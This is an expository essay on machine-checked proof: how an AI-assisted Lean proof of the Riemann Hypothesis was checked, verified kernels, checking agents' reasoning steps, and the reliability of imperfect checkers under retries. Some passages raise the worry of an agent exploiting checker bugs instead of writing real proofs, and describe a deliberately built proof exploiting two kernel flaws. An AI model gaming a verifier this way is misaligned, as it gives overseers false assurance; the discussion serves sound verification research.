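The remaining task was to confirm that the theorem called "Riemann Hypothesis" was Mathlib's. A library can reuse a familiar name or symbol for something else, so a theorem can look right but state something different. Statement-comparison tools address this as Rute proposed, by starting from a target file with the proofs left blank. Here this "challenge" file imported only Mathlib, and the tool compared it with the submission, including the definitions that the statements use and the definitions that those depend on. For the five theorems, this meant comparing 51,692 definitions,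 theorems and other declarations. The comparison mode of con-leche, one of the proof checkers described below, confirmed all five at 21:19 UTC. A separate tool called Comparator had passed the same stage in one run. Sutherland also compared 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies and found them byte-for-byte identical.

Competitions had already used such tools. The leaderboard of PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems, has used one called SafeVerify to check some submissions, according to Lean's package directory, Reservoir.

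Sutherland exported the proof as a file of 61.6 billion bytes so that the proof's own code would not reach the checkers. The file contains proof terms and definitions but no tactics that could run. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities on 21 November, reports that dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same file. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a machine with no network connection had also reproduced it by 22 November.

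Several programs then checked the proof. This was their state in Sutherland's log at 22:05 UTC on 20 November:

| Checker | Written in | What it read | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | Compiled modules, one by one | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about 18:17 UTC |
| Official kernel | C++ | Full export | Still running | No verdict yet |
| nanoda | Rust | Full export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
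| con-leche, newest version | Lean | Full export | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Lean | Compiled modules, one by one | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about 21:55 UTC |
| con-leche and con-ron, versions supplied with Lean | Lean and Rust | Full export | Declined | No verdict |

The older versions of con-leche and con-ron declined the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it, so their verdict amounts to "unknown". Similarly, lean4lean reached its step limit on five modules and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

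Accounts of the next two days disagree about whether the checks had finished. The joint statement of 21 November lists the official kernel, con-leche and con-ron among the programs that had checked the export. But ENTER.CO reports that two checks with the official kernel were still running on 22 November, and menow.fr reports that Sutherland's log listed some full replays as unfinished at 16:10 UTC that day. Xataka writes that all the kernels had accepted the export.

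The joint statement may have been based on somebody else's run, or on the module-by-module check, which the official kernel had finished on 20 November. The official kernel uses a single thread, so a full replay takes far longer than it does with nanoda. For con-ron, Sutherland's log of 20 November contains only the older version's refusal, and the joint statement gives no running time. The safest claim is that by the evening of 20 November the official kernel had accepted every module separately, and two independently written kernels had accepted the whole export.

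The verdict also covers one famous generalisation of the hypothesis, but only in the form that Alpöge stated. His other theorems include the corresponding result for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. The proof doesn't cover the many other L-functions that mathematicians study.

### Proving the checker correct

Breitner, the creator of con-leche, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people had found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel before 2026. AI models then became good at finding them, and a short burst of reports followed for Lean and other proof assistants. Some people began to worry that an agent might look for a hole in the checker to avoid the work of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent attempt this without being explicitly asked to.

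One response was to encourage more independent kernels, and Breitner counts 36 checkers in a public collection. But tests can't show that a checker would reject a false proof nobody has tried, whereas a proof of the checker's correctness can cover every possible input.

Carneiro (2024) took an important step towards such a proof with *Lean4Lean*, a checker for Lean written in Lean itself, which lets users state and prove theorems about the checker in the same language. It was the first complete alternative to the official C++ kernel and could check all of Mathlib, though it ran 20% to 50% slower. The project has since proved parts of the kernel correct, and this work has exposed one soundness bug, which the developers fixed. Even an incomplete proof can expose bugs, because anyone who tries to prove that a faulty step is sound will get stuck.

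Con-leche goes further. As de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, explains, the theorem about it is that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. A model gives each expression in Lean a meaning as a mathematical set, roughly as follows:

1. Each statement becomes a set with at most one element. A true statement has one element and a false one has none.
2. A proof of a statement becomes an element of that statement's set.
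3. If con-leche accepted a proof of a plain contradiction, the model would have to contain an element of the empty set.
4. The empty set has no elements, so con-leche never accepts such a proof.

This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking algorithm that would let a contradiction through. It also answers the worry that Lean's logic itself might be inconsistent, provided the set theory behind the model is consistent. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, as a later section explains.

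Trusting con-leche also means assuming that the official kernel checked the proof about it correctly. The circularity is limited, because a kernel bug would have to affect that particular proof, and other kernels can check the same proof. The theorem is about the program as written in Lean, so the compiler could still translate the program wrongly, or the runtime (the supporting code that a compiled program uses, for example to multiply very large numbers) could return a wrong result.

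Con-ron exists to reduce this last risk. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then used the tool Aeneas to prove that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. The Rust version's compiler and runtime are different from con-leche's, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that the same bug exists in both. Nanoda is also written in Rust but has no correctness proof, contrary to what ENTER.CO reports.

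Claude wrote con-leche and its correctness proof under Breitner's close supervision, and also helped to write the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. This could be a conflict of interest. Who wrote the correctness proof matters as little as it does for any other checked proof. Authorship matters more for whatever the theorem leaves out and for the theorem's statement. A person still has to read that statement and confirm that the formula means that everything con-leche accepts has a model.

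### How much several checkers add

Suppose that each of three checkers wrongly accepts one invalid proof in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three accept the same invalid proof is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000.

Now add a fault that all three share, which makes them accept one invalid proof in 10,000 together. The chance that an invalid proof gets past all three is now

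1/10,000 + 9,999/10,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000100001.

The total is still about one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the earlier figure. Adding a fourth independent checker would cut the second term by a factor of 1,000 but barely change the total. Halving the rate of the shared fault would halve the total.

These rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. For the Riemann proof, Xataka reports that Sutherland put the chance of something odd at "approximately zero". The arithmetic does show that the question to ask about a long list of checkers is what they have in common.

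| Possible shared fault | Checks it could mislead | What could still catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib's statement is wrong | Every checker and comparison tool | People who know the subject |
| Lean's logic is inconsistent | Every kernel that follows the logic faithfully | The correctness proofs of con-leche and con-ron, if set theory is consistent |
| The export program writes something different from what Lean compiled | Every checker that reads the export | The official kernel and lean4lean, reading the compiled modules |
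| Lean's compiler or runtime has a bug | con-leche and lean4lean | nanoda and con-ron |
| One kernel's author copied a mistake from another kernel | Both kernels | A kernel with a correctness proof |

If Mathlib's definition of the zeta function were wrong, every verification program could work perfectly and Alpöge's proof would still not prove the Riemann Hypothesis. Understanding AI therefore goes slightly too far in writing that the proof could be wrong only if all the programs had unnoticed bugs at once. The risk is small here because experts in number theory have studied the definition. For a new theorem with 4,000 lines of definitions, an error in those definitions would probably be the largest risk.

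Assuming that different checkers fail independently is reasonable for accidental errors, but much less so when someone is deliberately looking for bugs. According to Hindustan Times, programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. But in the summer of 2026, a flaw in the official kernel allowed it to accept invalid proofs, even when they were submitted through Comparator. Nanoda didn't have this flaw, but it had an unrelated one, and a researcher named Kumar built a single proof that exploited both, according to Lean's release notes. The developers have fixed both flaws.

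The multiplication above doesn't apply to a proof like Kumar's. An ordinary mistake might trigger a particular bug once in a billion attempts, but a proof designed around the bug triggers it every time. Security against an attacker therefore depends on whether each checker has any exploitable flaw. Proving a checker correct helps more here than adding a few more kernels, because it rules out a whole class of flaws.

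Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee, even without an attacker, because each invalid proof gives the checkers another chance to fail. Suppose an agent submits a million proofs, of which 10,000 are valid, and the checkers accept all the valid ones and one in 10,000 of the invalid ones. They will accept 99 of the 990,000 invalid proofs, so about 1% of the accepted proofs are invalid.

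## Keeping an argument coherent when its steps are checked elsewhere

An agent rarely has its whole argument checked at once. It might look up a date, add two prices, interpret a rule and draw a conclusion, but send only the addition to a checker. Its argument then mixes claims the checker has accepted with unchecked claims.

Such a mixture is *coherent* if it meets three conditions:

- The accepted claims don't contradict one another.
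- Every claim carries a record of the assumptions it rests on.
- When a checker rejects a step, the agent also withdraws whatever depended on that step.

If an agent's claims aren't coherent, it can't tell which of its conclusions the checkers' verdicts support. However, a coherent set of claims can still be entirely false.

### The checking loop

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes the general framework that later systems follow, called LLM-Modulo, in which a language model guesses a plan and external critics vet it. The model also translates plans into a form the critics can process and helps people complete vague specifications, but the framework does not rely on it for verification. The framework offers formal guarantees only "where possible".

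*A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) summarises the case for this division of labour. Several earlier claims that language models can plan came from tasks whose parts barely affect one another, or from trials in which a person kept prompting until the plan looked right. The parts of an argument usually do affect one another, which is why the loop below has to keep records:

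1. Split the argument into steps, each with one conclusion.
2. Choose which steps to send to a checker.
3. Translate each of those steps into a formal statement.
4. Run the checker.
5. Add each accepted conclusion to the context for later steps, along with its assumptions.
6. Repair or abandon a rejected step, and withdraw whatever rests on it.

*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines the loop precisely. P is the set of given premises, and K is the set of conclusions accepted so far, which starts empty. Each step is a triple (C, E, q). The context C consists of statements from P and K, the explanation E contains background knowledge that people normally leave unsaid, and q is the new conclusion. The solver tests whether C, E and ¬q can all hold together. If they can't, q follows from C and E, and it joins K.

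Suppose the shop's records show that Priya is the deputy manager and that she approved the $620 order. The agent concludes that a manager has approved it. This doesn't follow from the records alone, but it does once E contains the sentence "a deputy manager counts as a manager", which may well be wrong. The triple makes this assumption explicit, but the solver can't check whether it is true of the shop. LogicTrack leaves the acceptability of such background knowledge to a separate judge.

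The format in which the model submits a step matters a good deal. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes a training experiment in which a model had to write a complete Lean proof after each piece of ordinary reasoning. It succeeded 13.77% of the time on one set of logic problems and 4.35% on another. Most of the proofs that compiled consisted of a single automatic command with little resemblance to the written reasoning, so Lean had confirmed the theorem but not the model's argument for it.

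Repairing a proof can take many attempts, which a program can make quickly. In *Agentic Verification of Software Systems*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built an agent for the proof assistant Rocq that completed one proof in less than three minutes after attempting 59 commands, 48 of which failed. Training can reduce the number of attempts. The 4-billion-parameter model in *Sequent-Prover* went from 4.10 solver calls per problem to 2.52 after training, while its accuracy rose from 85.6% to 97.0%.

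### Checking while the agent reasons

*HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checks a model's mathematical reasoning as the model produces it. The model pauses at a step it considers critical, and a translator writes the step as a Lean statement. The statement has to compile, and the model has to judge its back-translation equivalent to the original step. A prover then tries to prove the statement and, in parallel, its negation. The model receives one of three results: the step was proved, it was disproved, or neither attempt worked.

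The system stores proved steps in a memory. For each new step, it retrieves the three most similar stored steps and adds them to the Lean statement as hypotheses. Later steps can then use accepted ones, but a mistranslated step can also do harm this way. If the hypotheses contradict one another, as with the clearance item, both the new step and its negation can be proved, and an agent that stops at the first proof won't notice the contradiction.

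HERMES raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, from 50% to 70%, or from 15 to 21 of the 30 problems. The 40% gain the paper highlights is relative to the original score. On the easier MATH-500 benchmark, where accuracy was already 95.8%, it rose to 98.4%. When Ospanov and colleagues removed the memory from a version of HERMES that used DeepSeek-V3.1, AIME accuracy fell from 66.7% to 60%, a difference of two problems.

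HERMES uses about as much computation as one unchecked attempt, partly because its translator and prover are small models. Methods that generate five solutions and pick the best use four to six times as many reasoning tokens. With a weaker model, Qwen3-8B, two of those methods outperformed HERMES when they chose from 20 or more solutions, but they used about 28 times as many tokens.

LogicTrack applies stepwise checking to logic problems in ordinary language, including questions about tax law. When a step scores too low, the model receives a short explanation of the failure and starts again from that step. Hu and colleagues compared LogicTrack with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, using seven models and eight benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy rose from 71% to 78%. On the tax-law questions, its accuracy rose from 60% to 73%, and the share of steps that the solver could not verify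 fell from 33% to 11%.

The gains weren't uniform. Gemini 2.5's share of unverified steps on the tax-law questions rose from 55% to 68%, and its accuracy barely changed. On LogiQA, a set of questions from a civil-service exam, GPT-4o-mini's share of unverified steps fell from 46% to 16%, but its accuracy also fell, from 62% to 55%. A model can apparently learn to make claims that are easy to verify but don't help much in answering the question.

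*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler checker on grid puzzles, in which clues determine who owns which pet and lives in which house. Claude Haiku, a small model, makes one claim per turn, such as "Alice, pet, cat". A program keeps a table of the values still possible for each person, rejects any claim that contradicts the table, and fills in any values that follow from an accepted claim. One version also shows the model which open question has the fewest remaining answers.

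On 35 puzzles from a public benchmark, Haiku solved none alone, 28 with the checker, and 34 with the checker and the hints. This took about seven model calls per puzzle and cost about a tenth of a cent. Haiku's score of zero alone is surprisingly low, though, since some puzzles had as few as two houses. The paper's answer-reading program had misread the longer output of another model, Claude Sonnet, so scoring errors may account for part of the gap.

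A smaller experiment tested the hints and the checking separately. In three runs on each of six puzzles, Haiku solved all 18 with hints but no error messages, and 13 with error messages but no hints. With the hints, it never contradicted the table, and on these puzzles it mostly needed to know where to look next.

SymStep's program checks only whether a claim is consistent with what it has already accepted, not whether it follows from the clues. Suppose one clue is that Bob has the cat, but the model begins with a guess that Alice has it. The table is still empty, so the program accepts the guess. When the model later reads the clue and claims that Bob has the cat, the program rejects the claim because it contradicts the guess. A record that marked the first claim as a guess and the second as a clue would show which one to drop.

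### Checking afterwards

Sistla and colleagues checked their agent's answers about code only after the agent had finished. Their translation into logic used a fixed list of predicates. One of these represents a value flowing from a named variable on one line of a file to a named variable on another line.

In the experiment on uninitialised variables, human readers judged 88 of the agent's 100 explanations valid. The tools confirmed 18 of those 88 after one translation, and 36 when the results of five translations were pooled. The translator had often left out facts that were in the explanation, and each new attempt supplied some of them. But each attempt can also add a false claim about the code.

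The studies report very different shares of steps that a checker could confirm, partly because they count different things.

| Study | What it counted | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Ospanov and colleagues | Steps already translated into Lean | 87% on MATH-500, 76% on AIME |
| Hu and colleagues | Reasoning steps of GPT-4o-mini on tax law | 67% without the loop, 89% with it |
| Hu and colleagues | Reasoning steps of Gemini 2.5 on tax law | 45% without the loop, 32% with it |
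| Sistla and colleagues | Valid explanations of uninitialised variables | 20% after one translation, 41% after five |

The HERMES figures, which look best, exclude every step that the model didn't send for checking or the translator failed to formalise. Of the translations that human experts audited, 14% on MATH-500 and 20% on AIME didn't match the original step.

Hu and colleagues argue for checking during the reasoning because a bad step can corrupt everything after it, and because a user may act on the finished answer before it is checked. The main advantage of checking afterward is that the checker can look at the whole argument at once, and an agent can use both approaches.

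A model can also be trained on the checker's corrections and then run without the checker. When Hu and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, the trained model got 68% of answers right without the solver, compared with 57% for the untrained model with it. But when they weighted each right answer by the share of its steps that passed the solver, the trained model scored 39% and the untrained model 47%. Training therefore produced more right answers, but a smaller share of the steps behind them passed the solver. The gain in accuracy is worth that loss in a quiz, but not when an agent is making a payment.

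### Five valid steps and a wrong refund

A customer returns two lamps that she bought 20 days ago. They cost $240 each, sales tax was 8%, and no manager has approved anything. The agent reasons as follows:

1. 20 days is within 30 days, so the request is in time.
2. Two lamps at $240 each come to $480, so the amount is $480.
3. The amount is at most $500, so the price condition holds.
4. The request is in time and the price condition holds, so the shop allows the refund.
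5. An allowed refund returns everything the customer paid, so the agent should send $518.40.

The agent sends each step to a checker separately, and all five pass. The shop then breaks its own rule by paying out $518.40 without a manager's approval.

The word "amount" changed meaning between steps. When the agent added up the lamps, "amount" meant the price before tax, as in the shop's catalogue. In the refund rule, it means the money that leaves the shop's account. Each check was correct for the meaning it used, but none covered both meanings.

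In LogicTrack, a model translates the context, explanation and conclusion afresh for every step, and nothing ensures that a word keeps the same meaning from one step to the next.

A shared vocabulary would have exposed the clash. If n is the price before tax and t is the money paid out, the addition establishes n = 480, but the refund rule depends on whether t ≤ 500. To connect them, the agent has to supply the tax equation, t = 1.08n, which gives t = 518.40. The price condition therefore fails unless a manager approves.

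Recording each step's assumptions exposes the error even if every step uses the same letter a. The record for the addition must include a = n, and the record for the rule must include a = t. In a single query with n = 480 and t = 1.08n, these assumptions imply that 480 = 518.40. A solver will find this contradiction immediately, but only if it receives the whole argument.

Engineers have long used *assume-guarantee reasoning* to join parts that different people have checked. Each part has a contract that lists assumptions about its surroundings and what is guaranteed if those assumptions hold. Tu and colleagues describe how this works in program verification, where conditions before and after a piece of code define the contract, and a tool turns the contract into statements to prove.

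Joining two parts requires a further proof that the guarantee of one implies the assumption of the next. In the lamp example, the addition guarantees n = 480 and the price check assumes t ≤ 500, so the statement to prove is "if n = 480, then t ≤ 500", which is false. Contracts still have to be proved after they are written. The agent that Tu and colleagues built proved only 30.9% of the statements from a set of test programs, although this was more than any of the five rival systems proved.

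Contracts can also depend on each other in a circle. Suppose the agent pays any refund that a manager has approved, and the manager's software approves any refund that the agent's check allows. Both programs satisfy their contracts and every assumption has a matching guarantee, but no human has looked at the refund. The two rules, m → allow and allow → m, also hold when both m and "allow" are false, so the rules alone establish neither. The simplest remedy is to order the parts and let each rely only on earlier ones.

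### Withdrawing what depended on a mistake

Someone tells the agent that "amount" doesn't mean the price before tax. Which of its conclusions should it give up? This is easy to answer if the agent has kept a list of reasons:

| Claim | Rests on |
|---|---|
| The request is in time | Purchase record |
| n = 480 | Catalogue |
| The price condition holds | n = 480; "amount" means the price before tax |
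| The shop allows the refund | The request is in time; the price condition holds |
| Send $518.40 | The shop allows the refund; payment record |

The price condition loses its support, so the agent withdraws it, then the permission, and then the payment. It keeps the date and the $480. If a manager now approves the refund, the price condition has a new reason, and the agent restores the permission and the payment without another check.

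A program that does this bookkeeping is called a *truth maintenance system*. *PACMI* (2026), which applies the idea to the memories of AI agents, traces it to Jon Doyle in 1979 and Johan de Kleer in 1986. Doyle's version stores the reasons for each belief and relabels the dependent beliefs when a reason fails. De Kleer's version records, for every claim, each set of assumptions that would be enough to support it. The price condition would have two such sets, one containing the catalogue and the reading of "amount", and the other containing the manager's approval. The agent can then compare what follows from each set without switching between them.

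Another principle of belief revision is that an agent should give up no more beliefs than it has to. It also shouldn't delete the withdrawn claim, because, as *PACMI* notes, an outdated record is still the right answer to a question about the past, such as why the agent offered the customer $518.40 on Tuesday.

Withdrawing claims is quick once their dependencies are known, but finding those dependencies is harder. Given a correct list of dependencies, the program in *Grounded Continuation* (2026) found every affected claim, including indirect ones, in less than a microsecond per query. *PACMI*'s benchmark comes with the dependencies already marked. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), a model extracts them from dialogue but sees only part of the stored memories. *TRACE* (2026) has one model propose possible conflicts between old and new statements, then uses a further check to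 examine each pair. Both stages rely on model judgments, so the paper offers no guarantee that they find every dependency.

When an agent checks its steps as it goes, the solver's acceptance of a triple (C, E, q) shows that q follows from C and E. The listed context is therefore sufficient, and nothing outside it can undermine q. An unchecked step lacks this assurance, because the model may list one reason and depend on another.

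### Forty steps at 99 per cent

Suppose an argument has 50 steps. A checker has accepted ten of them, and each of the other 40 has a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67.

A careful agent that is almost certain of every step should therefore expect one such argument in three to contain a mistake. The conclusion of a mistaken argument might still be true, by luck or because the faulty step didn't matter, but the argument no longer shows that it is true.

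A model's errors probably aren't independent. If each step has a 1% error rate and the errors always occur together, for instance because the model has misread the question, the chance that all 40 steps are right can be as high as 99%. If no two errors ever occur together, the chance is 1 − 40 × 0.01 = 60%. We can't tell which case applies from the error rate of a single step.

If errors are independent, a 40-step argument has a 99% chance of being entirely correct when each step is about 99.975% reliable, or roughly one error in 4,000 steps. Checking only some of the steps is usually easier than making every step that reliable, but the choice of steps matters. If one step is 80% reliable and the other 39 are each 99% reliable, the chance that all are right is 54%. Sending the weak step to a perfect checker raises this to 68%, while sending one of the others raises it only to 55%. HERMES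 lets the model choose which steps are critical, so the benefit depends partly on how well the model identifies its weak steps.

The logician David Makinson described the underlying puzzle, which philosophers call the *preface paradox*, in 1965. An author has good reason to believe every sentence in her book. In the preface she says that the book surely contains some errors, which she also has good reason to believe. Her beliefs can't all be true, because if every sentence in the book is right, the preface is wrong.

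Both beliefs are reasonable. If each of 300 independent claims is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all are true is about 5%, so the author should be about 95% sure that at least one is false. Some philosophers conclude that a person can rationally believe each of many claims without believing that all of them are true. Others would rather stop talking about plain belief in such cases and use only probabilities.

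If an agent enters all 300 claims into a solver as facts and adds that one of them is false, the facts become contradictory and the solver will derive any conclusion, as it did with the clearance item. The agent should instead enter its unchecked claims as assumptions and have the checker confirm a conditional: if A₁, A₂, … and A₃₀₀ are all true, then q. The checker can establish this conditional completely. How much confidence q deserves is a separate calculation, which has to use the probability that the assumptions are all true.

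### What to do with "unknown"

To test a conclusion q thoroughly, an agent asks the solver whether the premises can hold with q false and whether they can hold with q true. Each combination of answers means something different.

| Premises with q false | Premises with q true | What this shows |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Possible | q follows |
| Possible | Impossible | The negation of q follows |
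| Possible | Possible | The premises leave q open |
| Impossible | Impossible | The premises contradict one another |
| No answer | No answer | Nothing yet |

Only the second row justifies the claim that q is false. If an agent's premises leave q open, it can at least conclude that it needs more premises.

Real systems confuse failing to prove a claim with disproving it. For three of the 20 pairs of programs in the study of code by Sistla and colleagues, the agent correctly judged the programs equivalent, but the tool reported that they were not. In one pair, a programmer had replaced a "switch" statement with a chain of "if" and "else". The tool's vocabulary was too coarse to show that the two behave alike, so it reported a difference when it had only failed to prove equivalence.

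The same behavior accounts for some of the tool's successes. In one case, the agent wrongly assumed that two library functions were exact opposites. The tool flagged the assumption because the functions had different names, and would have flagged it even if it had been correct.

A benchmark can have this convention built in. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) translated 187 questions from a reasoning benchmark into Lean, which agreed with 99.0% of the answers marked "true" but only 36.6% of those marked "false". The gap reflects a difference in convention rather than an error, because the benchmark treats anything the rules don't establish as false, while Lean requires a proof of the negation. The benchmark's convention suits a railway timetable, where a train that isn't listed doesn't run, but not a list of approvals that the shop updates only overnight. An agent that relies on a list this way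 should record "this list is complete" as an assumption.

The agent should hold back the payment and record no answer until it has one. Reading "unknown" as "false" stops the payment when the agent can't confirm a manager's approval, but it can also let a refund through when it shouldn't. The shop also refuses refunds on clearance items, so if the agent can't find out whether the lamps were on clearance and records "not a clearance item", the refund goes through.

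LogicTrack treats undecided steps in a way that invites trouble later. A step's score is

λ × fidelity + (1 − λ) × verification,

where fidelity is 1 if the premises pass several checks and 0 otherwise. Verification is 1 for a proved step, 0 for a refuted one and some value between 0 and 1 for an undecided one. Suppose λ is ½ and an undecided step gets ½ for verification. If its premises pass, it scores ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. With a threshold of 0.7, the step goes forward and its conclusion joins the accepted set K. Partial credit is reasonable for deciding where to search next, since a solver may simply have run out of time. But every later step can now use the conclusion as though somebody had proved it.

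It would be better to carry the step forward as an open assumption and to mark everything that depends on it as open too. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) proposes a rule that fits this approach. At each revision, the agent re-examines everything that depends on a source that has changed since the last revision or on a check that failed then, so an unfinished check keeps coming up until something resolves it.

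The paper also considers a stricter policy, under which the agent accepts an update only when everything the update depends on has passed verification. This keeps out unsupported claims and still lets independent parts of the work continue. However, it also holds back some useful updates because nobody has yet been able to certify their support. In the lamp example, a customer might have to wait until Monday for someone to look up the clearance list.

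## Checkers that can be wrong

Some checkers make mistakes, and an agent that uses them needs to know how often. Suppose a shop refunds items that arrive broken, and a customer sends a photograph of a lamp with a cracked base, saying it arrived that way. There is no formula for telling whether the lamp cracked before or after delivery, so the shop's agent might ask a second model to judge the photograph. Programmers similarly rely on tests when nobody has proved their code correct.

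A checker's *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong submissions it accepts, and its *false rejection rate* is the share of correct submissions it rejects.

### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose 20% of a proposer's claims are right, and the checker accepts 95% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 claims, the checker accepts 190 of the 200 right ones and 40 of the 800 wrong ones. The chance that an accepted claim is right is therefore 190/230, or about 83%.

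Write p for the share of claims that are right, t for the share of right claims that the checker accepts, and f for its false acceptance rate. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(right | accepted) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

When the checker accepts a claim, the odds that the claim is right are multiplied by t/f, the rate at which it accepts right claims divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Here t/f is 19. If only 1% of the proposer's claims are right, a claim the same checker accepts has a 16% chance of being right. If 60% are right, the chance is 97%. To reach 99% with the original proposer, the checker could accept only about one in 400 of the wrong claims.

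In this example, f is 5%, but 17% of accepted claims are wrong. These two figures are easy to confuse, and they can even move in opposite directions. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the ordinary tests for two sets of programming exercises as the checker, and much more thorough tests to determine which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those by weaker models were wrong more often. One program was supposed to pick the positive numbers from a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers.

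In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) measured f instead and found it higher for stronger models. On one of the sets, the ordinary tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small model, and 31% of GPT-4o's. Iyengar calls this a replication, but it concerns a different quantity. Both findings can be true, because a strong model's mistakes are rarer but subtle enough that tests miss more of them. If the small model is right 5% of the time and GPT-4o 90% of the time, and every right program passes, then 22% of the small model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-4o's.

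Checkers can also do harm by rejecting correct work. Iyengar reports that when an agent had one attempt at each of 492 real software issues, filtering its patches through a language-model judge lowered the share it resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. The judge rejected good patches, and the agent had no second attempt to replace them.

### When the proposer tries again

An agent whose answer fails will usually try another. Iyengar gives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a right answer after N independent attempts at one problem, if the system submits an accepted answer at random:

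(pt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where s = pt + (1 − p)f

Here s is the chance that the checker accepts any one attempt. With the numbers above, s is 0.23. One attempt succeeds 19% of the time. Allowing five attempts raises the success rate to 60%, but no number of attempts can raise it above 83%.

Retrying looks much worse on a problem that the proposer can't solve at all. Every attempt is wrong, and each has a 5% chance of acceptance, so the chance of at least one false acceptance in 50 independent attempts is

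1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

Real workloads mix the two kinds of problem. Suppose that the proposer gets half of its problems right 40% of the time and never solves the other half. It is still right 20% of the time on average. The agent stops at the first acceptance or when it runs out of attempts:

| Attempts allowed | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | No answer | Share of acceptances that are right |
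|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 4% | 77% | 83% |
| 5 | 43% | 15% | 42% | 75% |
| 10 | 46% | 24% | 30% | 66% |
| 50 | 46% | 50% | 4% | 48% |

After the tenth attempt, nearly all the solvable problems are done, and fewer than 1% of later acceptances are correct. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit in this example is five attempts, even without counting the resources each attempt uses.

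Real problem sets can include both problems a model can solve and problems it almost never solves. The model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from MATH, a set of contest questions, 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at a problem would produce at least one right answer 96% of the time. Iyengar reports that the actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

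Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in their programming exercises. Models solved the easy ones within a few attempts, and false acceptances accumulated on the rest. The researchers gave each right program a value of 1 and tried several penalties for accepting a wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. The Code Llama models deteriorated more slowly, for reasons the researchers could not identify, so more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

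A checker's verdict should come with the number of failed attempts before it. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves that when a model passes a problem about once in N attempts, the expected share of accepted answers that are wrong rises with N. Human experts found the same rise when they re-marked accepted answers, but language-model judges underestimated the errors.

### Errors that more checking removes

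Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices (square tables of numbers) by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. Rūsiņš Mārtiņš Freivalds devised a much cheaper check of the result. The checker has the matrices A and B, and the proposer claims that their product is C:

1. The checker flips coins to choose a column r of zeros and ones.
2. It multiplies B by r, then A by the result, which gives A(Br). Separately, it works out Cr.
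3. It rejects if the two columns differ.

Each round takes about three million multiplications. For a small example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the proposer returns 51 in place of 50. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
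| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

Half of the choices of r expose the error, and for any wrong product at least half will. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry in some column j. The choices of r can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in the j-th place. Changing that place from 0 to 1 adds column j of D to Dr, so Dr can't be zero both before and after the change. At least one choice in each pair therefore exposes the error.

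With fresh coin flips, a wrong product passes all 20 rounds with probability at most (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. A correct product always passes. Even if a proposer submits 50 wrong products, the chance that the checker accepts any of them is at most about one in 21,000.

The bound holds for every wrong product because the probability comes only from the checker's random choice of r. A proposer who knew that the checker would choose r = (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C without being caught, so the checker has to choose r at random after it receives the answer.

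*Interactive proofs* extend this idea to a conversation. Suppose a prover tells a colour-blind checker that two pots of paint have different colours. The checker hides the pots, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, an honest prover always answers correctly. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and has a one in 1,048,576 chance of being right 20 times in a row, so 20 correct answers give the checker strong evidence that the colours differ.

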